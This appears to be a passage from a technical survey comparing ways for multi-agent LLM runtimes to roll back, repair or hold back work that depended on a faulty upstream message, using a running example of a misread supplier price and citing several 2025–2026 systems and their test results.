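
Khan checked the rule with Verus, a tool for proving statements about Rust programs. The main theorem states that no causal cascade occurs in any reachable state of an abstract model of the runtime. The proof shows that the model's starting state has no cascade and that every kind of step preserves this property. Khan also constructed a state that does contain a cascade, to rule out that the theorem holds only because the model cannot represent one.

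The preprint is inconsistent about how far this result extends to working software. Khan ends the section containing the proof by stating that nobody has yet connected the model to an executable program, but makes that connection in a later section. Khan describes a program with six operations (create, begin, read, write, commit and abort) and proves that each one's effect on the program's data matches the corresponding step of the model, so the theorem also applies to the program. The earlier remark is probably left over from a previous draft. The program's guarantee still depends on the verification tool being correct and on locks that make the steps happen one at a time.

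Khan's measurements come from a separate program that follows the same rules. Khan tested this program but did not verify it. One test built artificial chains of two, three or five operations and aborted the first operation in each, with 1,000 runs at each length. Aborting only the first operation left a cascade every time. The full rule never left one, because it also aborted every later operation in every chain, for totals of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dependents at the three lengths.

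### The test with real models

Khan then replaced the artificial chains with three agents handling ambiguous support tickets. A planner wrote a one-line plan, an executor read it and wrote a result, and a supervisor read the ticket and the plan and decided whether to retract the plan. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three fairly small models and replayed each session's content twice, once under the full rule and once under a baseline that withdrew the plan but left the executor's result in place.

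| Model | Plans retracted | Cascades under the baseline | Cascades under the full rule | Executor results kept under the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31 (15.5%) | 31 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89 (44.5%) | 89 | 0 | 55.5% |

In all 120 sessions with a retraction, the baseline kept a result that depended on a withdrawn plan, and the full rule kept no such result. Khan gives an upper limit of 2.5% for the true failure rate, which makes the test look more informative than it is. The executor always read the plan, so every retraction had to create exactly one cascade under the baseline and remove exactly one result under the full rule. Khan acknowledges that the outcome follows from the design of the rule. The test does show that the rule works with real model output and with supervisors that behave very differently.

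Khan calls this a live run of the verified runtime in one place, but says in another that the rule has not run under live agents. Both statements can be true if the models' output was real but the runtime processed it only afterwards, as the word "replaying" suggests. In that case, no agent had its work withdrawn while it was still working, and none had to start again.

In this test, a session counts as "corrupted" if it fits the definition of a causal cascade. Nobody checked whether the executor's result was wrong, whether the executor would have written the same thing without the plan, or whether the retractions were justified. On the same kind of ticket, Llama 3.2 withdrew almost half of its plans and Claude Haiku 4.5 withdrew none, so some of the discarded results may have rested on good plans.

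The test also does not show how often cascades happen in practice. Khan suggests that they are rare to moderately common, and cites a scan of 600 logged multi-agent runs that found nothing. But that scan looked for a different problem, in which agents act on values that others have since overwritten.

### Needless undoing and missed dependents

The main objection to undoing everything is that most receivers may not have relied on the message. Agents copy each other in on messages, post status updates and read whole files to find one line. In Khan's own measurements, a changed input altered some agents' decisions every time and others' never, which suggests that receiving a message can be very different from relying on it.

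The growth estimate for a team of 20 gives a rough count of the agents rolled back unnecessarily. After half an hour, about ten agents have received something derived from the error. If only half of the messages change what their receivers do, the error has misled about four agents, so undoing everything rolls back about six unnecessarily. After an hour, about nineteen have received something derived from the error and about ten have been misled, so nearly the whole team is rolled back although about half of it was sound.

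Defenders of the rule reply that a missed dependent costs more than repeated work. Let r be the cost of redoing one receiver's work, m the cost of leaving it in place if it relied on the error, and q the probability that it did. Undoing always costs r, while leaving the work alone costs qm on average, so undoing is cheaper whenever q is greater than r/m. If the work costs $2 to redo and the mistake would lead to a wrong payment of $400, undoing is cheaper for every receiver with more than a 0.5% chance of having relied on the error. Hardly anyone could estimate a language model's reliance that precisely, so for payments and similar actions the rule is probably right even if most of the undone work was fine.

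The harm from a missed dependent also tends to grow. One misled agent left in the team starts the spread again and, on the same assumptions, misleads about three others within half an hour. This second spread may last longer than the first, because the people responsible believe they have fixed the problem.

The reply is weaker when work takes a lot of effort to redo. If a team has spent two days on a software project and the error concerns the wording of a help text, r may exceed m, and then undoing a receiver is never worthwhile, even if it certainly relied on the error. Redoing the work is also riskier than the formula implies, because a re-run can replace a sound result with a faulty one.

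Undoing too much can create the kind of damage it is meant to prevent. Suppose P emailed the warehouse at minute 15 to book a delivery slot, which had nothing to do with the price. Rolling P back to minute 13 erases its record of the email and the work behind it, but the booking still stands. The rollback has orphaned a sound action, and P may then book a second slot.

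## The case for undoing only the work that lost its support

A narrower rule would keep work such as P's email to the warehouse, which had nothing to do with the price. Work that used the faulty message may still be sound if a second source supports the same conclusion. Supporters of the narrower rule would undo a piece of work only if the support left after removing the error is not enough to justify it.

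### Truth maintenance

The rule comes from truth maintenance, a technique artificial intelligence researchers developed in the 1970s for programs that reason from uncertain assumptions. Doyle, who built such a system in 1979, describes it as recording what information a program computed from what, and using those records to trace the consequences of a change. In such systems, the program either believes a statement at a given moment or does not. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead gives each statement a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds, where each set is enough on its own.

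Suppose R's message at minute 12 contained a delivery date as well as the wrong price, and the logistics agent L sent P a delivery forecast in the same minute. P concludes that the supplier is the cheapest and that the goods will arrive by Friday, so it decides to order.

| P's conclusion | Sets of sources that suffice | After R's message is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is the cheapest | {R} | No set left, so P loses the conclusion |
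| The goods will arrive by Friday | {R}, {L} | {L} is left, so the conclusion stands |
| Order from this supplier | {R} | No set left, so P loses the decision |

The decision to order needs both conclusions, so each set in its label combines one set from each conclusion's label. The possible combinations are R's message alone and R's message together with L's forecast. The program drops the second because it contains the first. DeCoste (1991) gives the full conditions for a label: no set contradicts itself, every set is sufficient, any other sufficient set contains a listed one, and no listed set contains another.

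To withdraw R's message, the program removes every set that contains it. The delivery conclusion survives, although P received and used the message. According to de Kleer, a contradiction should make a program give up only the statements it directly affects, and earlier systems required a single consistent set of beliefs because finding the affected statements took too much computation. Labels reduce this to a simple lookup. If R's price turned out to be right after all, P's first conclusion would hold again without new reasoning.

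This requires an exact record of every inference, which the programs of the 1980s could produce because they inferred by explicit rules. A language model produces no such record, so recent agent designs differ mainly in where they get the record of which steps depend on which.

### Repairing what a faulty memory has caused

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, take the record from the software that runs the agent. Their five-stage method, dependency-guided rollback repair, is for agents with long-term memory. It starts once a person or another program has identified the faulty memories.

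1. **Build the graph.** The runtime logs every memory read, claim, plan, tool call, tool result, answer and change to memory, along with the sources each step cited. The method turns this log into a graph with arrows from each source to whatever used it.
2. **Trace the affected steps.** The method follows the arrows from each faulty memory, or from the step that wrote it. Everything it reaches is a candidate for undoing. A step that merely came later is not.
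3. **Check for independent support.** A claim, plan, answer or memory change stays if it directly cites at least one source that is neither faulty nor a candidate. The user's request does not count, because it prompts a step without confirming it. A step that passes cannot serve as support for another candidate, so two affected claims cannot keep each other in place. Tool calls and their results stay or go with the plan behind them.
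4. **Plan the rollback.** The method deletes the faulty memories, and quarantines an unsupported memory if it repeats a detail found only in a faulty one. It marks unsupported steps as invalid and selects those that could have influenced the final answer.
5. **Replay selectively.** The agent redoes the selected steps in their original order, using the sound steps as fixed context, and always writes a new final answer.

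The third stage is looser than truth maintenance because it treats every cited source as sufficient on its own. P's decision to order depends on both R's message and L's forecast. L's forecast is sound, so the check would keep the decision and the instruction to B, although the forecast contains no price. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar example, in which a travel plan survives because one unaffected source supports its destination but not its budget. In their main test, the check passed 141 of 143 memories derived from affected steps.

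That test had 150 cases in shopping, travel booking and customer support. The researchers planted a faulty memory in each and kept only cases in which it changed the final answer. They ran each method once, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The strongest competing method used a language model to judge what needed repair. The next table converts the published rates into numbers of cases. Its third column counts the repaired cases in which the agent answered correctly again when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory.

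| Method | Correct after repair | Correct again when asked later | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 of 150 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Same, without the support check | 132 | 97 | 6.5 |
| Same, replaying almost every step | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |
| Language model judges what to repair | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |

Dependency-guided repair corrected the most answers of the complete methods, 85.3% compared with 77.3% for the rival method. However, 26.6% of its repairs failed when the same request came again, compared with 12.1% of the rival's, so the rival produced more lasting repairs. Most of the relapses involved outdated memories that should have been deleted earlier. The support check made recovery slightly worse, but it reduced model calls and preserved all sound memories instead of 98.6%. In this test, narrower undoing saved work but somewhat reduced lasting correctness.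 In a smaller test of 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, the method corrected 34 answers and the next best corrected 27, and few of either method's repairs failed later.

### Work that is still running

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for handling mistakes discovered while other agents are still working. Its main case is a user who changes a request midway, but a corrected price would have the same effect. The system treats a workflow as a graph of steps that read shared data. It wraps the data so that each access records the exact field read, such as the budget within a plan, and whether the step used it as content or to decide what to do next.

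When a correction arrives, REVISE identifies the changed fields, finds the steps that read them, and follows the graph to the steps that built on those. A finished or running step remains valid only if nothing it read has changed, every step it built on is still current, and the system still permits any effect it would have. How REVISE responds to each step depends on how far that step has progressed.

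| State of the step | Affected by the correction | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Recompute | Reuse the result |
| Running | Cancel, and recompute if still needed | Let it continue |
| Not started | Hold back, and run on the new data if still needed | Start as planned |

REVISE undoes every dependent, but field by field instead of message by message. It recomputes any step that read the wrong price, even if the price made no difference, and does not check whether the step has a second basis. If P's packaging work read only the packaging fields, REVISE would keep it.

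The decision to keep a step is also provisional, because a running step may read more fields later or another correction may arrive. Before an output or a tool's effect leaves the system, REVISE compares everything the step read with every correction since the step started, and rejects the step if they overlap.

In all 15,939 tests that Qi and colleagues ran, REVISE ended with the same result as a complete restart on the latest data. A single load test accounted for 15,000 of these, so the 300 runs with deliberately awkward timing, such as several corrections in a row, are probably more informative. In applications built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart and 43.6% fewer than redoing everything after the first affected step. When they replayed work on real code repositories, REVISE recomputed only 12.9% less than redoing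 everything after that step, and total time barely changed.

Narrow recovery can save more work when corrections often leave part of it untouched. Qi and colleagues examined 30 episodes from real coding sessions in which a user sent a message while the agent was working. Twenty contained a genuine revision. In ten of those, everything after the first conflict seemed to need redoing, and in six, a separate branch of the work appeared unaffected. They chose the episodes to cover different types, so the counts do not measure frequency. They also caution that one cannot tell from the logs whether the six branches were independent.

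### Conclusions that lose their basis in storage

Other conclusions stay in memory for weeks before anyone uses them. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the paper on dependency-guided repair, studies agents that publish software libraries and similar objects. An agent should publish only objects that pass verification, but it may skip the check if its memory holds a passing verdict. In one simulated history, a library passes because the model it uses passed, and the model passed because a signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice revoking the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The stored verdict was true when the agent recorded it, and the key appears in neither the verdict nor the request.

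Their system, Tether, adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions of the objects it depends on. The model that writes the memory fills in this field when it records the verdict, because the document that names the components is usually in its context then. When an agent later looks up the verdict, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything it reaches has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, Tether shows the agent the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. The stored copy doesn't change, so the verdict is treated as settled again as soon as all its support holds.

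With Tether, a verdict in a shared store becomes unsettled for every later reader. Unlike Time Warp, which uses anti-messages, Tether sends no cancellations to dependents. It does not reach copies that an agent has already read into its conversation.

The main test used 60 simulated histories. Agents with a plain fact memory, which stored the same kinds of records without the links, published 844 of the 1,364 objects whose failure lay upstream (62%). Agents with Tether published four (0.3%). The plain-memory agents did worse when the failure was further away, publishing 55% of the objects one link away and 71% of those three or more links away. Each agent saw only a few stored records per request. When plain-memory agents relied on an outdated verdict, they published 645 of 657 failing objects if none of the records they saw mentioned the failed object, and 199 of 318 if one did.

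Wang and colleagues also tested the equivalent of undoing everything, a rule that treats every earlier verdict as unsettled once any failure is on record. For upstream failures, this rule was as safe as Tether, but it needed 0.83 checks per object, while Tether needed 0.63, about a quarter fewer.

These results depend on the links arriving with the verdicts. In another test, some histories described the dependencies between objects in a separate session. When that session came before the verdict, the memory writer captured only 84% of the links, and agents using Tether published 9.4% of the upstream failures. When it came after, the memory writer captured only 66% of the links, and the agents published 22.1% of the failures. Agents using the broad rule published none of these failures in the same test, but made 0.85 checks per object compared with Tether's 0.60.

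### Asking the model for its reasons

Tether copies its links from documents, whereas *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026), a single-author workshop preprint, asks the model to write down its own reasons. A language model extracted facts from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had since been retracted. It then merged names that it judged to mean the same thing and wrote summaries of related facts, and a program derived further links by fixed rules. Ordinary clean-up, which deletes just the facts extracted directly from retracted papers, lowered the share of searches that returned unsupported material only from 32.2% to 28.0%.

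Choudhary's system makes the model attach a receipt to every item it produces. A receipt lists alternative bundles of source statements, each supposedly enough to justify the item. If a retraction leaves at least one bundle intact, the item stays. A receipt has the same form as de Kleer's label, but the model may be wrong about its own reasons. Choudhary therefore tested the receipts by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the same model five times whether it would still reach the conclusion.

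This test covered two withdrawals, the 61 retracted papers and all statements of one type that Choudhary treated as unsound. Receipts for merged names matched the model's later answers in 68% and 85% of cases, but receipts for summaries matched in 33% and 36%. Every wrong summary receipt kept material that the model would no longer have written. The model had listed support for individual sentences, but the system treated each bundle of support as enough for the whole summary. One supported sentence could preserve a summary whose other sentences had lost their basis, just as one supported destination preserves a travel plan in dependency-guided repair. With a separate receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%, and the clean-up could keep 33 of 35 affected summaries by cutting only the unsupported sentences.

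Choudhary's recommended policy for the original receipts was to trust those for merged names and delete every affected summary. This reduced contaminated searches to 0.4% and 0.8%. Deleting every item with any withdrawn source on record reduced them to zero and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the valid results. Here too the narrow rule was no safer than the broad one, and it saved only a modest amount of work. The groups were small, with 7 to 29 affected items each. The test also has a blind spot, because the model may reproduce a fact from its training when no surviving source supports it.

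Rebuilding the whole collection without the retracted papers and comparing the two versions would not have shown which items depended on those papers either. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

### Letting a running agent judge for itself

An agent that is still working can also assess a change when it happens, without a stored list of reasons. The system in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works this way. It is designed for agents that change the same files or servers at the same time, so its usual trigger is a conflict between sound actions rather than an error. Every tool declares which objects it reads and writes. When one agent changes something that another has read, the runtime adds a notice with the new value to the second agent's context. That agent decides whether its plan relied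 on the old value and redoes only the actions that did. The runtime ranks the agents at the start and sends notices only from earlier-ranked to later-ranked agents, because two agents that notified each other could keep revising their work forever.

In one test, agent A repaired services that were running a faulty software image, while agent B set up a trial copy of one of them. B had copied the faulty image before A replaced it. When B was notified of the replacement, it changed the image in its copy and kept the rest of its work. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds when the system discarded B's work and B started again.

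Lyu and colleagues ran 100 trials on ten pairs of conflicting tasks. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, at nearly the same cost. In five trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered to it. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such mistakes. The tasks were short, so the trials don't show whether models apply this kind of rule reliably in longer work.

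Under this approach P would receive the correct price without returning to minute 13, and could keep both the warehouse booking and its record of the email. But P would have to judge how far it had relied on the wrong price while that price and seven minutes of reasoning from it were still in its conversation. CoAgent does not rely on that judgment for actions that nobody can reverse, and blocks a payment or an outside email until every earlier-ranked agent has committed.

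### When nobody recorded the dependency

The main weakness of all these designs is that they leave faulty work in place when the record is missing a dependency, and that work then looks as if someone had checked it and found it sound. If B read the wrong price in a shared spreadsheet and the log did not record that read, none of these systems would undo B's purchase. The broad rule has this gap too, but the narrower designs also need to know what each piece of work used, so their records can go wrong in more places.

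Tether's tests show how directly such gaps turn into errors. When the researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of its links at random, agents published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the upstream failures. Distance makes this worse. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links has a gap with probability

1 − (1 − p)^d

which at p = 10% comes to 27% for a chain of three.

Researchers have answered this objection in several ways. Wang and colleagues limit dependency-guided repair to agents whose software logs the necessary identifiers, and accept that some damage will go undetected where identifiers are missing. For Tether, Wang and colleagues advise an agent that cannot tolerate a single bad publication to verify everything whenever links may be missing. Choudhary would test each type of receipt before relying on it, and delete the affected items of any type that fails the test.

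Qi and colleagues' REVISE system has the most systematic way of handling incomplete records. When it can identify only the earliest point that a correction might affect, it redoes everything after that point. When it can't find a safe point, it restarts the whole workflow. In all 48 test cases without detailed records, it recovered as a full restart would. This protects against gaps that the system can detect. But a record with no trace of the spreadsheet looks complete, so nothing would trigger REVISE to widen the recovery.

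How accurate the record must be depends on the cost of a mistake. At the earlier costs of $2 for redoing the work and $400 for a wrong payment, leaving a receiver's work in place makes sense only if the chance that it relied on the error is below 0.5%. If half of all receivers relied on the error and the record wrongly clears a share s of those, the chance that a cleared receiver relied on it is s/(1 + s), so the record may miss at most about one dependent in 200. Tether's memory writer missed about one link in 600 when the links arrived with the verdict, which would be good enough for a direct dependent, but it missed one in six or one in three when they arrived in a separate session.

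## The case for holding actions until earlier work is checked

Neither way of undoing work gets B's money back from the supplier. Some designers therefore prefer to stop the cascade before it reaches the outside world. B would still prepare the payment, but would not send it until the work it depends on had passed a check.

Holding actions until earlier work is checked is output commit with a stricter condition. An action is released only when the work behind it is settled, meaning that the work and everything it depends on have each passed a check.

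### What has to wait

Designers can forbid agents to read unsettled work, meaning work that a check might still reject, or they can let agents read it but forbid them to act on it. Under a reading ban, no cascade can start, because agents never build on unsettled work. Databases do the same when they let transactions read only committed data. Under an action ban, agents may read unsettled work and build on it, but the system holds back every external effect until the work behind it has settled. A cascade can still happen, but it stays inside the system, where rollback can undo it.

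Suppose every step in the running example gets an eight-minute check that starts as soon as the step ends, and checks can run in parallel. As before, R sends its price at minute 12, messages take a minute to arrive, P needs three minutes to write its instruction, and B needs one minute to prepare the payment. The table leaves out the earlier messages.

| Minute at which | No checks | Action ban | Reading ban |
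|---|---|---|---|
| R's price passes its check | – | 20 | 20 |
| P finishes its instruction | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| P's instruction passes its check | – | 24 | 32 |
| B has the payment ready | 18 | 18 | 34 |
| The payment leaves, if all is sound | 18 | 26 | 42 |

If R's check instead finds the misreading at minute 20, P and B lose no work under the reading ban, because neither has seen the price. Under the action ban, P loses seven minutes of work and B loses three, if logs let them return to just before the bad messages. The system deletes the payment, which is still in the queue.

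B's payment has to wait until R's and P's work has been checked, as well as B's own. B did exactly what P told it to do, and P drew a sensible conclusion from the price it had, so a check that compares each agent's output with its input would pass both. Only a check of R's reading against the quotation can find the error. A system that released the payment as soon as B's own work had passed could therefore still send the wrong amount.

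The action ban also covers P's email to the warehouse. If P sends it at minute 15, the email goes into a queue. If P then rolls back to minute 13, the system deletes the email along with the work that led to it. The warehouse never receives the booking, so P cannot book a second slot by accident. If the earlier work is sound, the email leaves at minute 24, nine minutes late.

A chain of agents has to wait for every check in turn under the reading ban, but for little more than the length of one check under the action ban. The action ban loses this advantage when an action returns something that other agents need. For example, if B's next step requires the supplier's order number, B has to wait until the order has been placed.

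Checking earlier work during a hold only helps if the check finds the error. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested missed most of the runs that could no longer be saved, and a check that poor would only delay most wrong payments by a few minutes. Even a hold with no check may help a little, because the agents that Duan and colleagues studied often corrected their own errors within a few steps.

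### How Atomix decides when an action may leave

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that sits between agents and their tools and applies a form of the action ban. It groups reads and actions that must succeed or fail together into a transaction, usually one phase of an agent's work in which it reads, plans and acts. Transactions have numbers that set their order, and each goes through four stages.

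1. **Execution.** The agent calls its tools, and the runtime lists every resource that the transaction reads or changes.
2. **Sealing.** When all calls have returned, the orchestrator closes the list. If a tool later tries to add something, the runtime aborts the transaction.
3. **Frontier check.** Each resource has a frontier, a marker that shows up to which number all work on that resource has finished. The transaction waits until the frontier of every resource on its list has reached its own number.
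4. **Settlement.** The runtime confirms that nothing the transaction read has changed since, runs any extra check that the designer has attached, and releases the actions it was holding.

If e(T) is the number of transaction T and R(T) is its list of resources, T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

The orchestrator may move a resource's frontier to e only after every transaction on that resource numbered below e has committed or aborted. Transactions wait only for lower numbers, so two agents that use each other's results cannot wait for each other forever. An agent that hangs can still block higher-numbered transactions until the orchestrator aborts its transaction.

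Suppose R's, P's and B's transactions are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the price and the instruction are treated as resources. B's list contains the instruction, whose frontier cannot reach 3 until P's transaction has finished. P's list contains the price, whose frontier cannot reach 2 until R's has finished. The payment therefore waits for R as well as P, although B never touched the price. This works only if somebody has declared the messages as resources. Mohammadi and colleagues list adapters, which connect tools to the runtime, for things like files, web pages and customer orders. A message from one agent's conversation to another's would need its own adapter.

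How the runtime treats an action depends on whether anyone can undo it.

| Kind of action | Examples | When it runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database write, file edit | At once | The runtime reverses it |
| Compensatable at a cost | Hotel booking with a cancellation fee | At once | The runtime cancels it, but the fee remains |
| Bufferable | Change to local files or memory | On commit | The runtime discards it |
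| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | On commit | The runtime discards it |

In the main example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The bookings run immediately, so the agent receives real confirmations and can carry on. The runtime queues the email and notifies the agent. If the flight booking fails, the runtime cancels the other bookings in reverse order and drops the email. The hotel still sees the booking made and cancelled, which Mohammadi and colleagues accept as a consequence of working with ordinary booking services. They also point out that if a transaction contains two irreversible actions and the second fails after the first has been released, no runtime can undo the first.

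The test for changed data may miss cases where an agent reads a value that is later rolled back. In the published algorithm, a resource's version number goes up only when a transaction commits. Suppose P reads a price that R wrote to a database, R's transaction then aborts, and the runtime restores the old price. The version number has not changed, so P's reading still looks current. Mohammadi and colleagues state that the design as a whole prevents agents from relying on uncommitted values, but the algorithm as printed does not seem to guarantee this for actions that run at once. Khan's commit condition would close this gap because it also requires every predecessor to have committed.

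A more serious limit for the running example is that Atomix by itself checks only that earlier work has finished, not that it is correct. In one test, it let through all 22 invalid commits when no extra check was attached, and none when there was one. Without such a check, R's transaction would finish at minute 12 with the wrong price, P's would follow, and the payment would leave at minute 18 as before. To catch the error, a designer has to attach a check to R's transaction that compares the price with the quotation.

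### Atomix with several agents

In a test of competing agents, four agents worked on the same customer order, some trying to cancel it while others changed its delivery address. Without coordination, they committed about five contradictory changes per run. Locking the order during each call did not help, because an agent's plan could go out of date between reading the order and writing to it. With Atomix, they committed none in 100 runs. A lock on the whole workflow was equally safe, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and they had to wait even when they were working on different orders. With 64 agents sharing a single lock, this unnecessary waiting grew to 2.4 seconds per task, while Atomix added none.

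These agents followed scripts. When a real model, GPT-4o mini, ran between reading and writing, uncoordinated teams of four agents committed three contradictory changes per run and teams of eight committed seven, while Atomix again committed none.

Another test included 500 emails that should not be sent because their transactions abort. Atomix blocked all 500 and delivered all 500 legitimate emails. A system that relied on compensation alone sent 400 of the emails it should have blocked, and one that replayed work from a checkpoint sent 200. Two older techniques also blocked all 500, but only after the researchers had written special code for the email tool.

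All this depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When the email tool had the wrong class, 300 of the 500 emails escaped. When the resource descriptions were too narrow, 66 of 200 trials produced contradictory changes. When the orchestrator moved a frontier too early, all 200 trials committed out of order.

The tests therefore support Atomix as protection against outdated data and failed calls, but none involved an error discovered after other agents had built on it. The prototype runs in a single process, and a version for agents on several machines exists only as a sketch.

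### Cordon's commit condition

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat an entire task as one transaction, even if it takes many rounds of model calls. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if they were real. Emails, messages and other external effects go into an outbox. Meanwhile the runtime draws a lineage graph, which records which results went into which later results, changes and effects. The condition for committing a transaction T is

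commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Transaction T may commit only if three conditions hold at that moment. The whole transaction must satisfy the constraints C, which consist of the user's current intention, the authority granted to the agent and the system's policy. All external effects E must still be in the outbox. The system must still be able to restore everything that the writes W and the deletions D changed. If any condition fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the effects in the outbox.

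Cordon checks the task as a whole because each step can look harmless alone. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Reading logs and telling colleagues about an outage are both normal. The problem appears only in the path from the key through the summary to the message, which Cordon can trace in the lineage graph before the message goes out.

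If R, P and B worked under one such transaction, the payment would wait in the outbox, linked through the instruction and the price to the quotation. It would probably still pass Cordon's nine published conditions. These cover problems such as secrets leaking to outsiders, untrusted input leading to sensitive changes, and overly broad approvals, and an honest misreading of a price breaks none of the conditions. A designer could add a condition that a payment must match the quotation, and the graph would then show which quotation to check it against.

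The two systems also differ in how long an action waits. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend keeping each group of actions that must settle together as small as possible. In Cordon, the payment waits until the entire task is ready to commit. This leaves more time for a check to find an error, but delays everyone who needs the result.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products, such as filters on outgoing text or rules for single tool calls, stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's conditions address, so this result mainly shows that the mechanism works as intended. When a person had to approve the risky actions and always agreed, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. All tests ran in one agent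 product and none involved several agents, so nobody has measured how a transaction shared by a team would perform.

### Working ahead while the check runs

Checks can be slow and expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several common ways of checking a model's output, such as asking the model to criticise its own answer, taking a majority vote among several answers, or asking another model to judge. Checking a single output took up to 28.9 times as long as producing it and cost up to 53.2 times as much. A team of agents that waited for every check before reading any output would spend most of its time waiting.

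Their system checks only some of the steps. It starts with the last step of a workflow, because an error there cannot be corrected later. It then checks the first step, followed by the steps that combine the most inputs, until the budget runs out. The remaining steps may never be checked individually, so by the strict definition the final result is often not settled.

Sherlock starts later steps while it is still checking an earlier one. For example, P would begin once R had sent its price, before the check on R's work had finished. If the check changed the price, Sherlock would return to R's step, discard everything that depended on the original price and rerun those steps with the corrected one. Sherlock runs ahead only as many steps as fit within the duration of the check.

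This is worthwhile because checks often change nothing. For instructions, programming and mathematics, most methods left at least 60 to 80% of outputs unchanged, though for tasks that use tools, some left only 10 to 13% unchanged. When a check does change an output for instructions or tool use, Sherlock keeps the dependent work if the wording of the old and new outputs is similar enough. For programming and mathematics, such comparisons did no better than chance at showing whether two answers were equivalent, so Sherlock discards all the dependent work.

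The next table gives the average time that working ahead saved, compared with waiting for each check.

| Test set | Time until all steps had run | Time until the last check had finished |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step instructions | 51% less | 22% less |
| Mathematics | 53% less | 31% less |
| Programming | 63% less | 49% less |

For external actions the last column matters more, because the system cannot send a payment until the last check has finished. Final answers were also 18.3% more accurate on average than without any checks. That gain comes from the checking, and working ahead only reduces the delay. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model. A stronger model would probably need fewer corrections, which would make working ahead more attractive.

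### Steps that may never run early

Sherlock's method of recovery is to throw away a result and compute it again, which does nothing for a payment. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, sets out which steps may run early at all. The paper goes further than Sherlock, since it lets a step start before the previous one has produced any output, using a guess at what that output will be. Its rule applies equally to work on an output that nobody has checked yet. A step may run early only if at least one of these conditions holds:

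- It has no side effects, as when a model writes a text or a tool looks something up.
- Running it again with the right input overwrites the first result, as when both runs write to the same database entry.
- The system holds its external effect back, for example as a draft or in a queue, until the check has passed.

All other steps have to wait, however large the expected gain. Fareed reasons that the calculation of gains and losses counts only wasted computation as a loss, so it gives the wrong answer when a mistake can do any other harm. P may therefore plan the order early, and B may look up the supplier's bank details and queue the payment, but B has to wait before sending it.

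The condition about overwriting gives less protection when several agents share data. If R writes a wrong price into a shared spreadsheet and corrects it eight minutes later, the spreadsheet ends up right, but another agent may already have read the wrong price. The system would need either to record which agents read such a write or to put the write in the queue.

### When working ahead pays

For steps that may run early, the choice comes down to the time saved against the work wasted. Suppose a check takes T seconds, and b agents could use the result while it runs. Let s be the value of finishing one second sooner, c the cost of one agent working for one second, and p the chance that the result is wrong. If the result is right, working ahead saves T seconds, worth sT. If it is wrong, the b agents have wasted bcT between them. Working ahead therefore pays on average when

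(1 − p)·sT > p·bcT

Dividing both sides by T and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) < s/(bc)

The length of the check cancels out, because a longer check raises the possible saving and waste in the same proportion. In one of Fareed's examples, a workflow worth $10 takes 100 seconds, so each second saved is worth $0.10. Let p be the chance that the earlier work fails its check. If each agent costs $0.02 per second, working ahead is worthwhile with four agents when p is below 0.56, and with 20 agents when p is below 0.20.

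Fareed's own rule has a setting for how much an operator cares about cost. At the most cautious setting, the expected gain must be at least the full cost of a failed attempt, which changes the limit to p ≤ (s − bc)/(s + bc).

| Agents working ahead | Pays on average if p is below | Most cautious setting allows p up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.20 | never |

In Sherlock's tests, checks typically changed up to 20 to 40% of outputs in programming and mathematics. If every change corrected a real error, four agents should work ahead before the checks finish, but 20 should usually wait. With some methods, checks changed around 90% of outputs on tool tasks, and at that rate even a single agent should wait.

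The formula assumes one level of dependents, all of which start at once. In a real team, dependents pass the error on, so the number of agents working from a wrong result grows while the check runs. Under the earlier estimate for 20 agents that each send a message every ten minutes, the average number of dependents is about 0.6 during a ten-minute check, 3.5 during a half-hour check and 9 during an hour-long check. The limits for p are then 0.89, 0.59 and 0.35. Longer checks therefore favour waiting, although the length of the check cancels out in the simple formula.

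The formula also assumes that nothing leaves the system. If a wrong payment of $400 could go out while the check was running, the right-hand side of the first inequality would gain a term of $400 × p, which does not shrink when the check is short. With four agents and a one-minute check, working ahead would be worthwhile only if p were below about 1.5%, compared with 56% without the payment. This is a strong reason to keep payments in a queue even when the agents work ahead.

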